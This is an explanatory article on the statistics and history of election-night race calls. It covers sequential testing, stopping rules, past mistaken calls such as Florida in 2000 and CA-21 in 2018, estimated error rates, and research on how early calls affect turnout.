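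Suppose officials draw ballots at random from a very large electorate, and a candidate has either 51% or 49% of the vote. Each ballot for the candidate multiplies the likelihood ratio by 51/49, and each ballot against divides it by the same number. If each kind of mistake may happen at most 0.5% of the time, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.995/0.005 = 199, or 1/199. Since (51/49)¹³³ is the first whole power above 199, the test stops when one candidate is 133 ballots ahead, however many ballots that takes.

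The sequential test needs about 6,600 ballots on average, while a sample whose size is fixed in advance would need about 16,600 for the same error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The saving disappears only if the candidates are almost exactly tied. With an exact tie, the test takes an average of 133², or about 17,700, ballots and still ends in a call for one candidate.

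Wald's threshold is closely related to a win probability. If vote shares of 51% and 49% for the candidate were equally likely at the start, a likelihood ratio of 199 to 1 means a 199/200, or 99.5%, chance that the candidate is ahead.

The calculation assumes that draws are independent. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for making predictions from incomplete data, points out that measurements arriving over time usually depend on each other. Statisticians later extended Wald's test to such data, but the extended test's guarantees hold only as the series becomes infinitely long. Election returns can also depend on each other, as they probably did in Bihar.

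### Checking the count again and again

Suppose two candidates have equal support, and after every batch of votes an analyst tests whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. At the usual 5% level, one test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and the risk grows with each further test. The same happens with repeated checks of ordinary confidence intervals. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, for evenly spaced tests on accumulating data, the risk is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 25% after twenty and 32% after fifty. With unlimited testing, the analyst would eventually find a false difference.

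If a desk's win probabilities are calibrated and it calls each race the first time a candidate reaches 99.5%, no more than 0.5% of its calls will be wrong in the long run, even if it checks after every ballot.

To prove this, we can group the called races by everything the desk knew when it made each call. Each race belongs to exactly one group because the desk calls it only once. If the probabilities are calibrated given all that information, at most 0.5% of the calls in any group are wrong. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so it is also at most 0.5%. If a desk calls 1,200 races at 99.5% and another 800 at 99.8% because a large batch of votes took the probability past the 99.5% threshold, it should expect 6 + 1.6 = 7.6 wrong calls out of 2,000, or 0.38%.

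The proof does not depend on the number of checks. This is consistent with Armitage and colleagues, who assumed a tie, where any finding of a difference is false. The 0.5% is an average over a mix of races, most of which are not close. Among the closest races, a much larger share of calls can be wrong.

The proof also requires the probability to be right given everything seen so far. This is a stronger kind of calibration than a forecaster can verify by comparing all the 90% forecasts with their results. If an analyst calculated the probability from the latest batch alone, the figures might be well calibrated at any fixed time. But over thirty batches, one is likely to look extreme by chance, and the analyst would call the race on that batch while ignoring the other 29.

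If the model is wrong, the error rate within a group can be anything, and frequent checks lead to more wrong calls. The desk calls as soon as the model's estimated probability reaches the threshold, which will often be when the estimate is too high. This is why 5.8% of the calls made with a 99.5% threshold in Bihar were wrong.

### Boundaries from clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before all the patients have finished treatment. They want to stop early if a drug clearly works, without raising the risk of approving one that doesn't. Group-sequential designs solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Two common versions keep the total risk of a false positive at 5% over five evenly spaced checks. The table shows how many standard errors from zero the result must be at each check.

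| Check | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Total risk of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence to stop early, yet its final threshold is only slightly stricter than it would be with no earlier checks. That suits an election count, where the first returns are the least representative. Election updates do not arrive on a fixed schedule, but Lan and DeMets later adapted the method to allow irregular checks, as long as their timing does not depend on the results.

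Stochastic curtailment is closer to what a decision desk does. Researchers estimate how likely the finished trial is to give a particular answer, rather than testing only the data so far, and stop if that answer is nearly certain. The estimate depends on what they assume about the missing data. In the earlier example, the leader is 32,000 votes ahead with 200,000 left to count, and the forecast of the leader's share of those votes has a standard deviation of 4 points, or 16,000 votes on the margin. If the forecast is that the remaining votes will split like those already counted, the expected final lead is 40,000 votes and the win probability is 99.4%. If the forecast is an even split, the expected lead is 32,000 and the probability is 97.7%.

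Both methods control the errors that come from looking at random data several times, but they assume that later patients resemble earlier ones, so neither can correct a biased counting order.

### The rules that American desks publish

The AP calls a race only when the trailing candidates unquestionably cannot catch up, and it does not publish a probability. In *How does AP call races?* (Meir, 2024), David Scott, who oversees the agency's election work, says its standard is to be right 100% of the time. Under the cost formula, that would mean no delay is ever long enough to justify any risk of a wrong call. The AP does accept some risk, since it calls most races before the count is complete, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

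The AP publishes limits for close races. According to WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners*, it may decline to call a race when the top two candidates are less than 0.5 percentage points apart. In state legislative races, it may hold off on election night if the margin is below 2 points or 100 votes. It can make exceptions for important races, such as one that decides who controls a legislature.

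The same limit in percentage points represents more votes where more people voted. Half a point is 25,000 votes in a state with five million voters, but only 100 in a district with 20,000. The AP therefore looks at the lead in votes when a recount is possible. Of more than 30 statewide recounts since 2000, only three changed the winner, and all three races were decided by hundreds of votes. In 2020 the AP called Wisconsin for Joe Biden even though his lead of less than a point entitled Donald Trump to request a recount. Biden was more than 20,000 votes ahead, and the recount in the two largest counties changed the margin by 87 votes.

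Some organizations also guard against wrong calls by requiring staff to agree. For the closest and most important contests, everyone on the AP's decision team has to agree. Decision Desk HQ requires unanimity for its final projections, as well as approval from its head of data science, according to *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (Singh, 2026). Under a unanimity rule, a call has to wait until the most doubtful member is convinced. The rule protects less well against a mistake in data or a model that all the members rely on.

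Stated confidence thresholds don't reliably predict which desk will call first. Decision Desk HQ says it made the call before the AP in 79% of its projections in the 2026 cycle, by a median of 18 minutes, even though it requires 99.9999% confidence. Each desk measures confidence with its own model, so a desk that receives results sooner, or whose model has smaller estimated errors, can meet a stricter threshold earlier.

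The AP and NBC both wait until the last scheduled poll closing to call a race, however lopsided it is. The cost formula cannot explain this rule because it leaves out any harm from a correct call, which might discourage some people from voting while they still can.

### "Too early" and "too close"

Desks use the same words for an uncalled race but do not always mean the same thing.

| Term | AP | NBC |
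|---|---|---|
| Too early to call | Officials are still counting regular ballots | There is too little data to determine the margin, or a candidate has a significant lead that does not yet meet the standard for a call |
| Too close to call | Only provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots remain, and there is no clear winner | The desk is statistically confident that the final margin will be under 5 points |

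NBC's definitions come from NBC New York's *Too early vs. too close to call* (2024). If 70% of the votes are in and a decision desk projects a one-point lead with a standard deviation of one point, a final margin above five points would be at least four standard deviations away. NBC could therefore describe the race as too close to call, while the AP would still describe it as too early. NBC's label is a forecast of the final margin, and it doesn't rule out a call later that night, since a candidate can win safely by three points.

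NBC also has a "leaning" category for races where it is confident the leader will win but expects to need more time to reach its standard. The AP has no equivalent because it does not name likely winners.

The AP is equally strict about control of Congress. It waits until it has called 218 House seats for one party, and it does not use a national model to predict the rest. It counts a seat without naming a winner only when all the possible winners belong to the same party. This can delay a safe call. Suppose a party has won 215 seats and has a 90% chance in each of ten others. If those races are independent, the chance that it wins fewer than three of them is about one in 2.7 million, which would satisfy even a 99.9999% rule. Correlated errors would raise that chance, so a desk would need a good estimate of the correlation before calling control at that point.

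### Early classification of time series

Computer scientists study the general form of this decision as early classification of time series. Measurements arrive one at a time, and a program has to predict which class the whole series belongs to before it is complete. In an election, the classes are the possible winners and each batch is a measurement. A prediction ŷ at time t, when the true class is y, has the cost

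L = Cₘ(ŷ|y) + C_d(t),

where Cₘ is the cost of a misclassification and C_d the cost of the delay. W and D are the simplest case.

Most methods have two separate parts: a classifier that estimates the probability of each class and a trigger that determines when to stop. The simplest trigger is a probability threshold like NBC's, except that a computer sets the threshold by trying many values on past series and keeping the one with the lowest average cost. This trigger is myopic because it uses only the current probability.

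Other triggers anticipate what later measurements may show. One method, Economy, groups past series by the classifier's confidence at each step and estimates how often they moved from one confidence level to another. It uses these estimates to predict the cost of stopping at every future step, and stops when no later step has a lower predicted cost. Another method, Calimera, directly predicts the difference between the cost of stopping now and the lowest cost it could reach later.

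Renault, Bondu and colleagues compared these and other triggers on 77 collections of time series, using the same classifier throughout. When all misclassifications carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily, the plain threshold was among the four best methods, along with Economy and Calimera. In many of the collections, each series had been rescaled using its complete data, which would not exist at the time of an early prediction. The ranking hardly changed on 34 collections without this flaw.

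The result is less relevant to election calls than it looks. The researchers varied the penalties for misclassifying and for waiting, but except when waiting was free, the penalty for a misclassification was never more than nine times the penalty for waiting to the end. At that ratio, the simple rule requires only 89% confidence. The test therefore provides little evidence about rules that treat a wrong call as 200 times as bad as the wait.

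In a second experiment, the penalty for missing a rare event was 100 times the penalty for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. Economy was the best method overall, and the plain threshold fell out of the top group. The threshold still did fairly well, because the delay penalty only began to rise sharply after about 60% of the series, by which point the classifier had usually been confident enough to stop. Removing the step that calibrates the classifier's probabilities made Calimera much worse but the threshold method only slightly worse.

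More recently, *Alert* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the trigger by trial and error. At each step the program either waits or predicts, and once it predicts, its reward is the negative of the total cost. Over many series, it learns which choice has the higher expected reward in each situation. This approximates the backward calculation for Vₖ when the probabilities are unknown.

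All these methods depend on knowing the costs, which are hard to estimate and can change. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) tested triggers that keep learning after they are in use, while the classifier stays the same. One version mostly uses the thresholds with the lowest costs so far but sometimes tries others, and it can discard old results to adapt when costs change. In the experiments, continued learning made the methods more robust to changing costs, and reinforcement learning gave strong and stable results. Because the data were synthetic, the results show that the approach can work, but not how much a decision desk would gain from it.

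Some of these methods can learn only if the rest of the series remains visible after the prediction and the prediction does not affect it. Vote counts meet this condition once the polls have closed, because officials go on counting whatever the desks announce. A bigger obstacle is that a desk makes few wrong calls, so it has little evidence of what they cost. The standard problem also treats every prediction as final, whereas a desk can retract a call. In their 2024 survey, Renault and colleagues listed revocable decisions among the extensions that still needed work.

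## How often early calls have been wrong, and why

A call can fail because the desk is wrong about the lead, the number of votes left to count, or how those votes will split. American television networks made all three mistakes in one night in Florida in 2000.

The networks relied on the Voter News Service (VNS), which ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the AP owned jointly. VNS ran exit polls, collected vote counts and sent its owners projections based on both. CNN and CBS shared a decision desk and the other networks each had their own, but all the desks worked from the same VNS data.

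### Florida 2000: the call for Gore

Most of Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, but those in the western panhandle stayed open until 8. NBC called the state for Al Gore at 7:49. CNN, Fox and CBS followed within 13 minutes, and ABC made the call on television at 8:02, according to FAIR, a media-criticism group. VNS and the AP made the same call. By about 10 p.m. they had begun to withdraw it.

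The call was based on exit polls in 45 of the state's 5,885 precincts and on the first actual votes from a few sample precincts. According to testimony by the AP's president, Louis Boccardi, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001), the exit poll showed Gore ahead by more than six points shortly after 7 p.m. The AP's editors had expected a very close race, so they waited for real votes. They made the call after the first sample precincts reported and Gore's lead held.

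The exit poll had overstated Gore's support, but a comparison with the votes VNS had by 7:40 suggested that the poll had understated it. Those votes came from eight precincts that were not typical of the sample. ABC's inquiry identified this misleading comparison as one of three errors behind the call, along with a poor estimate of the absentee vote and the wrong choice of baseline. ABC concluded that it would probably not have made the call if any one of the three had been absent.

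VNS had not polled Florida's absentee voters by telephone, largely because of the cost. CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped*, which summarises press reports of an internal VNS review, says VNS expected absentee ballots to make up 7.2% of the vote and to be 22.4 points better for George W. Bush than election-day votes. They made up 12% and were 23.7 points better for him. Konner's *The Case for Caution* gives the forecasts as 7.5% and 15.3 points. The error added between 1.2 and 1.7 points to Gore's projected lead if these gaps refer to the candidates' margin, or twice as much if they refer to Bush's share of the vote.

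The third error came from the swing method. VNS's software compared the sample precincts with a single past election, and it selected the 1998 race for governor over the 1996 presidential race. Paul Biemer, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute, which VNS had hired to review its methods, testified that using the 1996 race would have given a very different estimate and prevented the call. Running both comparisons would have shown the desk that its confidence depended on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

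VNS's models allowed for one wrong call in 200. Konner points out that this figure mainly reflected sampling error. It did not fully account for other problems, such as voters who refuse an interview, and only 51% of those approached in 2000 agreed to one. In the Tampa area, the exit poll was off by 16 points in Gore's favour. Biemer's team concluded that the margins of error on the desks' screens were too small and that the decision rule was unsuitable for data that kept arriving. They recommended a sequential rule of the kind Wald developed.

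Another mistake delayed the correction. Officials in Duval County mistyped a figure and gave Gore 40,000 extra votes, and VNS's checks failed to reject a report that gave him 95% of the county's vote. Boccardi said the AP might have withdrawn its call sooner without the error.

### Florida 2000: the call for Bush

Fox called Florida, and with it the presidency, for Bush at 2:16 a.m., and the other networks followed within minutes. VNS's figures at 2:10 showed Bush about 50,000 votes ahead with 179,713 remaining, so Gore would have needed almost 64% of them. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the CNN and CBS desk, later said, "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000."

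Both numbers were wrong. More than 359,000 votes were still to come, twice the estimate. According to Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, the lead was closer to 30,000. A faulty memory card from a Volusia County precinct with 585 registered voters had recorded 2,813 votes for Bush and minus 16,022 for Gore. The table shows how each mistake affected the share Gore appeared to need.

| Bush's lead | Remaining votes | Share of the remainder Gore had to exceed |
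|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (reported) | 180,000 (estimated) | 63.9% |
| 30,000 (corrected) | 180,000 (estimated) | 58.3% |
| 50,000 (reported) | 360,000 (corrected) | 56.9% |
| 30,000 (corrected) | 360,000 (corrected) | 54.2% |

Many of the remaining votes were in the strongly Democratic counties of Broward and Palm Beach, so Gore could easily have won the 54% he needed. VNS's model predicted that the remaining votes would cut Bush's lead by about 30,000. With the correct lead, the model would have projected a tie.

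The desks had ways to catch the Volusia error. An observer at the county's election office noticed Gore's total drop, and a review had traced the problem to the precinct by 1:24 a.m., more than 50 minutes before the first call for Bush. The AP ran a separate count, and the state published its own. In the AP's count, Bush's lead fell from about 45,000 votes shortly after 2 a.m. to under 16,000 within 15 minutes. ABC believed that VNS was already using the AP's figures as a check, but VNS had never connected them.

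Neither VNS nor the AP called the state for Bush. The AP's reporters and editors in Miami and Washington thought Gore still had a slim chance, even before the correction and despite the low estimate of remaining votes. At 3:11 a.m., the AP told newspapers demanding to know why it had not named a winner that Bush's lead was down to about 6,000 votes and the result was uncertain.

Five networks reached the same conclusion within minutes of each other on election night in 2000, but the later calls added little evidence to the first because all five relied on the same faulty total. Their agreement still looked like strong confirmation, and *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*, a study of the broadcasts, observes that the networks largely failed to tell viewers about their common source.

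The inquiries disagreed about how much competition had contributed to the errors. CNN had commissioned a report from Joan Konner, James Risser and Ben Wattenberg, who blamed excessive speed and overconfidence in the polls and the experts. They cited the short gaps between the networks' calls as evidence of a race to be first. Those gaps are weak evidence by themselves, because desks that receive the same data at the same time will often act together. Mitofsky said he would have called Florida for Bush without hearing anyone else's call. Testimony from ABC's president, David Westin, is stronger evidence. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the people on a desk feel great pressure once four competitors have named the next president and they have not. ABC decided to shield its analysts from other networks' calls.

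CNN's panel recommended that networks call states using counted votes instead of exit polls and sample precincts. That would have prevented the call for Gore but not the one for Bush, which relied on the vote count. The panel also recommended comparing vote totals from several sources, which would address the second mistake.

Bush won Florida by 537 votes in the certified count. The second call was therefore correct, although the evidence at 2:16 a.m. did not justify it.

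### Late postal votes in California in 2018

In California's 21st congressional district, the desks' election-night totals were correct, but ballots counted later reversed the result. The AP called the race for the Republican David Valadao at 10:59 p.m. on 6 November 2018. The Los Angeles Times (2018) put his initial lead over the Democrat TJ Cox at about 4,400 votes. *Race Call Retraction in CA-21* (Finnigan, 2018) put it at 8% at the end of the night. Together, these figures imply that officials had counted roughly 55,000 votes, just under half of the two candidates' final total of 113,616.

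Cox therefore needed only about 53.8% of the remaining votes. He received about 54.5% and won by 862 votes. Even without knowing the final total, a desk had reason to take a Cox win seriously, because Hillary Clinton had carried the district by 16 points two years earlier and late-counted ballots in California often favour Democrats. But Valadao was seeking a fourth term, and Roll Call's *Democrats Poised to Flip Another California Seat as AP Retracts Call* (2018) notes that one forecaster had rated the seat "Likely Republican". Valadao's eight-point lead must have seemed to confirm that rating.

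The desks withdrew the call at different times. Courthouse News reported that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had moved the race to a toss-up, with Valadao's lead down to 1,983 votes, while the AP's call still stood. Decision Desk HQ withdrew its call on 21 November, when Valadao was still ahead. The AP withdrew its call on 26 November, when Cox took the lead by 438 votes, according to its report *Democrat Edges Ahead in California US House Contest* (2018). Salon's *AP retracts election-night call in California as yet another Democrat pulls ahead* (2018) reported that the AP then said it would make no new call before certification.

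Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight argued that the AP should have retracted its call two weeks earlier, the Washington Examiner reported. A call means that the desk is practically certain who won, so the desk should retract it once that certainty is gone. If the desk waits until the lead changes hands, the called candidate's chance of winning may already have been near 50% for days.

### A disputed number of ballots in Seattle

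In November 2025, Decision Desk HQ called Seattle's mayoral election for the incumbent, Bruce Harrell, and withdrew the call the next day. His challenger, Katie Wilson, won by about 2,000 votes. A spokesperson for Decision Desk HQ blamed incorrect data about how many ballots remained to be counted. King County Elections, the office that runs the count, disputed this.

As in Florida, an estimate that was too low would have made the lead look safer than it was. Washington state votes almost entirely by post and accepts ballots that arrive after election day with a valid postmark. An accurate count of the ballots officials hold on election night can therefore be much smaller than the number they eventually count.

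It is unclear from the public explanations whether the county supplied a wrong figure or the desk misunderstood a correct one. Either way, the desk relied too heavily on a single estimate. Trussler warns that until a county has finished counting, its total vote is a guess, even if the desk has spoken to local officials. A desk can protect itself by repeating the calculation with the largest number of remaining votes it considers plausible. In Seattle, the desk also had to allow for late ballots, which usually favour the more left-wing candidate, as they did in 2025.

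### Arizona in 2020: right, but perhaps too early

Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on election night in 2020. The AP followed at 2:51 a.m., while ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited until 12 November. Biden won by 10,457 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, so neither Fox nor the AP had to retract its call.

The AP explained soon afterwards that it estimated officials had counted 80% of the expected vote, about 2.6 million ballots, and that Biden led by roughly 130,000. Trump would have had to win the remaining votes, about 650,000, by 20 points. Many of them were postal ballots from Maricopa County, where Biden had done well, and the AP expected them to help him. Fox's desk also defended its call, saying the remaining votes could not give Trump a large enough advantage.

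The AP underestimated both the number of votes left to count in Arizona and Trump's margin among them. The state's final total was almost 3.39 million, so about 790,000 votes remained. Trump needed to win them by only about 16.5 points, and he won them by about 15. Postal ballots that voters returned late were much more Republican than those counted first.

Silver wrote during the count that Biden was the favourite but that nobody should have called the state, and that the desks should withdraw their calls. The later returns support part of this criticism. Suppose the AP expected the remaining votes to split evenly and required 99.5% confidence. Trump needed to win those votes by 20 points to carry the state, so the standard deviation of the forecast had to be no more than 7.8 points. The error was 15 points, or almost two standard deviations. An error that large in Trump's favour should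 happen in only about one in 40 forecasts. If the AP expected Biden to win the remaining votes, its error was even larger.

One large miss does not prove that the desk underestimated its uncertainty. The AP does not publish the standard deviation it used, and a sound forecast will sometimes miss by two standard deviations. The desks can also point out that their allowance for a large error was just enough. But Biden's win doesn't show that the call met a 99.5% standard when the AP made it.

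An outsider would need the desk's forecast from the time of the call, and its errors in many similar races, to judge whether the call was justified. On the available figures, the Arizona calls were better supported than the call for Bush in Florida, because the totals were accurate and the desks had allowed for a substantial Trump lead in the uncounted ballots. The AP's claim that a trailing candidate has no path to victory still overstated how safe the Arizona calls were.

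### The retractions since 2016

Decision Desk HQ lists nine publicly documented retractions in national races since 2016. It attributes six to the AP and four to itself, counting California's 21st district for both. It competes with the AP for customers, so it has an interest in making its own record look better than the AP's. The list also includes calls that turned out to be right as well as calls that named the wrong winner.

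| Race | Retracted by | What happened to the original call |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan presidential primary, 2016 | Decision Desk HQ | Wrong |
| California 21st district, 2018 | Both | Wrong |
| Texas 23rd district, 2018 | AP | Right in the end |
| North Carolina 9th district, 2018 | AP | The state threw out the result |
| Missouri 1st district primary, 2020 | Decision Desk HQ | Wrong |
| Georgia 7th district primary, 2020 | AP | The list gives no outcome |
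| Georgia 13th district primary, 2020 | AP | The list gives no outcome |
| California Senate special primary, 2022 | AP | The list gives no outcome |
| New Jersey 11th district primary, 2026 | Decision Desk HQ | Wrong |

Independent reports support the three AP entries from 2018. The AP itself reported the California retraction. According to Fortune (2018), the AP first called the Texas race for the Republican Will Hurd, but then the lead changed hands. Withdrawing the call was reasonable because the AP could no longer be confident in it, and Hurd's eventual win by 926 votes does not make the first call a good one.

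Even a perfect forecast of the reported count would not have prevented the AP's retraction in North Carolina. The AP called the race for the Republican Mark Harris on 9 November, after the Democrat Dan McCready had conceded. It withdrew the call when the state elections board refused to certify the result because of alleged fraud with absentee ballots, as Political Wire's *AP Retracts Call of North Carolina House Race* (2018) reported. The board later ordered a new election.

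All four of Decision Desk HQ's retractions on this list followed calls for the wrong candidate. Between one and four of the AP's six did, depending on the two Georgia primaries and the California Senate primary. The totals are therefore misleading about which organisation has been wrong more often. Decision Desk HQ also acknowledges the Seattle retraction, which it leaves out of the national comparison.

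The AP has said its 2020 calls were 99.9% accurate overall and 100% accurate in races for president and Congress. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the two Georgia congressional primaries unless it covers only the general election or counts calls after corrections. With 5,000 contested races, 99.9% accuracy would still mean about five wrong calls in one election, which a list of national races can leave out.

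Counting retractions as mistakes can also overstate the number of wrong calls in older records. Konner includes New Mexico in 2000 among the states with mistaken calls because the networks withdrew their projection for Gore. Gore then won the state by 366 votes, so the desks had originally named the winner, as they had in Texas.

### Estimating an error rate

CBS's president, Andrew Heyward, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the networks' projection method had produced six bad calls in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s. That is about one in 330. The assumed risk of one in 200 would have allowed ten errors in 2,000 calls, so the method did slightly better than its target.

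That average came mostly from lopsided races, so it understated the risk in a close one like Florida. If nineteen races in twenty carried no risk, all six errors would have come from the remaining 100, an error rate of 6%.

In the general elections from 2016 to 2024, Americans voted in about 2,500 races for the House, Senate and president, counting the presidential race in each state and Washington, D.C., separately. The AP withdrew three of its calls in these races, or roughly 0.12% if it called practically all of them. Only one of the three, in California's 21st district, clearly named the wrong winner, which puts the error rate at roughly 0.04%. With a single error, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.001% to 0.22%.

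The same calculation gives Decision Desk HQ an error rate of 0.04% if it also called nearly all of these races. Its other three national errors were in primaries, where past results are less useful. No comparable count of its primary calls exists, so calculating a combined rate requires assuming a total. If it made 10,000 national calls in all, its four errors would again give a rate of 0.04%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.10%.

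Decision Desk HQ's stated confidence of more than 99.9999% allows at most one wrong call in a million, and all of these rates are far higher. It covers tens of thousands of contests, including local ones, but even if it had made 50,000 calls, five wrong ones would be one in 10,000, a hundred times that limit. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of five or more errors in 50,000 independent calls would be about one in 400 million.

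The company may not have used this threshold in its early years, but it made two wrong calls within about three months, in Seattle and in New Jersey's 11th district. Even if it had made 10,000 calls in that period, a generous assumption, an error rate of one in a million would give only a one-in-20,000 chance of two or more errors. The likely explanation is that the model's 99.9999% does not include the chance that the figure for remaining ballots is wrong or that election-day voters differ sharply from postal voters.

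Decision Desk HQ's list contains no retractions for November 2026, although it includes the New Jersey primary from February. The list is undated, so it does not show whether every midterm call stood.

### What the faster desks gained

A faster desk accepts these risks so it can tell its customers sooner who won. In the 2026 cycle, Decision Desk HQ's median lead over the AP was 18 minutes, and its average lead was 24 because a few long delays pulled the average up.

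If the 18-minute median covers only the 79% of races that Decision Desk HQ called first, its typical lead across all races was smaller. It would have been at least 18 minutes ahead in only about two races in five (half of 79%), and it had no lead in 21% of races. These figures come from the company, which has not published the times for every race.

The difference was much larger in the 2024 presidential election. Decision Desk HQ's *Election Night 2024 By The Numbers* (2024) puts its call for Donald Trump at 1:22 a.m. and Fox's at 1:46. The AP, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC followed between 5:30 and 5:34, about four hours after Decision Desk HQ.

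A disagreement about one or two states can become a larger disagreement about when to call the presidency. Decision Desk HQ called Alaska first, and its call of Pennsylvania then gave the winner enough electoral votes. Fox called the same two states in the opposite order. The AP and the other four networks named the winner only after calling Wisconsin. A desk that is a few minutes faster in most states can be hours faster nationally if its competitors are still waiting for the state that decides the election.

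In 2020 Decision Desk HQ called Pennsylvania and the presidency for Biden shortly before 9 a.m. on Friday 6 November, about a day before most networks did so on Saturday. It was right in both presidential elections, but two elections are too few to tell much about its error rate. The thousands of ordinary races give a better measure, and in those its calls usually came only minutes earlier.

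## What a wrong call costs, and what waiting costs

A decision desk that calls a race 18 minutes before its rivals can judge whether the lead was worth the risk only if it knows how much harm comes from a wrong call and from waiting. Researchers have measured how early calls affect turnout and how slow results affect trust. For most of the other harms, such as lost viewers or a concession made too soon, there is little evidence beyond the accounts of the people involved.

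### Turnout when the polls are still open

A call can keep people at home even when it names the right winner. Someone who hears that the race is over has less reason to stand in a queue, and a person who stays away also casts no vote in the other races on the ballot. The number of votes lost is

N × h × g,

where N is the number of people who would still have voted, h is the share of them who hear the call in time, and g is the share of those who then give up. If 100,000 people have yet to vote, 40% hear the call and 10% of those stay at home, the call costs 4,000 votes.

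In the best-known American case, NBC announced at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on 4 November 1980 that Ronald Reagan had beaten President Jimmy Carter. Polls on the West Coast stayed open until 11 p.m. Eastern, and Carter conceded before they closed.

John Jackson of the University of Michigan tried to measure g directly. His data set, Jackson (1984), *Media Predictions and Voter Turnout in the United States, Election Day 1980*, comes from telephone interviews in January 1981 with people who had already taken part in a national election survey. Interviewers asked when they had voted and whether and when they had heard early results, and the data include checks on whether each person had voted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did TV change Election '80?* (1981) reported turnout among people who had not yet voted by late in the day.

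| Region | Had not heard the projections or the concession | Had heard |
|---|---|---|
| East, not voted by 6 p.m., two hours left | 60% | 33% |
| West | 84% | 64% |

In the West, turnout was 20 points lower among people who had heard the news, so about a quarter of those who would otherwise have voted seem to have decided not to.

The eastern figures give reason to doubt that reading. People there with two hours left at 6 p.m. had to vote by 8, before NBC made its call at 8:15. Yet the gap was larger in the East than in the West. The Michigan team pointed out that the networks had made it clear much earlier that a landslide was coming. But people who stay at home in the evening are more likely to have the television on, so some of those who heard the news may not have voted even without it. If so, the comparison overstates g in both regions.

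Delli Carpini (1984), in *Scooping the Voters?*, used votes in all 435 congressional districts instead of personal recollections. He averaged each district's turnout over the four presidential elections from 1968 to 1980 and measured how far 1980 was from that average. Turnout was 2.1 points below average in the 245 districts where the polls had closed before the call, and 3.2 points below in the 190 where they were still open. The difference, 1.1 points, is the estimated effect of the call. The estimated effect for congressional races was 1.0 points.

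This method understates any real effect by a quarter, because 1980 is one of the four elections in the average. If the call cut turnout by 4 points, it would also lower the average by 1 point, so the measured drop would be only 3. Correcting for this raises the 1.1 points to about 1.5. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about zero to 2.2 points for the uncorrected figure. The congressional difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

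According to Delli Carpini, other studies' estimates ranged from no effect to Jackson's potential decline in turnout of 6% to 12%. If a quarter of those who heard the news before voting then didn't vote, 24% of all voters would have to have heard it in time for turnout to fall by 6%. A 12% fall would require 48%, which is hard to believe because NBC made its call at 5:15 p.m. Pacific time.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging, because many of the 190 districts closed their polls within an hour of the call, when few people were left to vote. In California, Oregon and Washington, turnout was 4.2 points below average, or 2.1 points worse than in the districts where polls had already closed. The same correction raises that 2.1-point gap to 2.8 points. This is still well below Jackson's range, and some of it may be a regional difference unrelated to television.

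The differences in how people voted were larger. Carter's vote was 3.1 points further below normal in the late-closing districts. Reagan's showed no difference, and the vote for other candidates, mainly the independent John Anderson, was 2 points higher. Some Carter supporters may have felt free to vote for Anderson once Carter had lost, or Anderson may already have been more popular in those districts. Delli Carpini also could not separate the effect of the call from that of Carter's concession.

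None of this was enough to change the presidential result in any state. In races for Congress, the two parties' votes differed from normal by a combined 4.7 points in the Republicans' favour, and 14 seats were won by less than that. An estimate that adjusted for each district's demographics reduced the number to five, four of them won by Republicans. The call could have changed the result in those five seats, but it is not known whether it did.

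### The dispute over Florida's Panhandle

In 2000, the networks began mistakenly calling Florida for Al Gore 11 minutes before the polls closed in the state's western Panhandle, a strongly Republican area. Republicans claimed that the call had discouraged up to 20,000 people from voting, but FAIR called that improbable.

The economist John Lott estimated that the call lost George W. Bush at least 10,000 votes. *Is causal-process observation an oxymoron?* (Beck 2005) describes his method, relying on a critic's account of a then-unpublished version of Lott's work. Lott fitted a regression to turnout in Florida's counties at four elections, with a usual level for each county and a statewide change for each year. Together these predict each county's turnout in 2000. Republican turnout in the Panhandle was lower than predicted, and Lott attributed the shortfall to the call.

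An article copied into the mailing-list message *Has anyone seen more of this analysis or any of the data?* appears to give the same calculation. It covers the elections from 1988 to 2000 and finds a 4% greater reduction in Republican votes than in other votes, or about 1,000 votes in each of ten counties.

The political scientist Henry Brady instead started with the number of people who could still have voted. According to Beck, Brady reasoned that about ten minutes of voting remained, and earlier surveys indicated that people vote at a fairly even rate through the day, so slightly more than 4,200 people of both parties would have been expected to vote in that time. Brady combined this with earlier research on how the media affect turnout and concluded that Bush had lost fewer than 100 votes.

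The table follows the steps of such a calculation. The second row is Brady's figure, and the first is calculated from it, assuming a 12-hour voting day. The shares in the last three rows are illustrative.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Election-day voters in the Panhandle | about 302,000 |
| Due to vote in the last ten minutes | 4,200 |
| Bush supporters, if they were two thirds | 2,800 |
| Heard the call in time, if one in five did | 560 |
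| Gave up because of it, if one in ten did | 56 |

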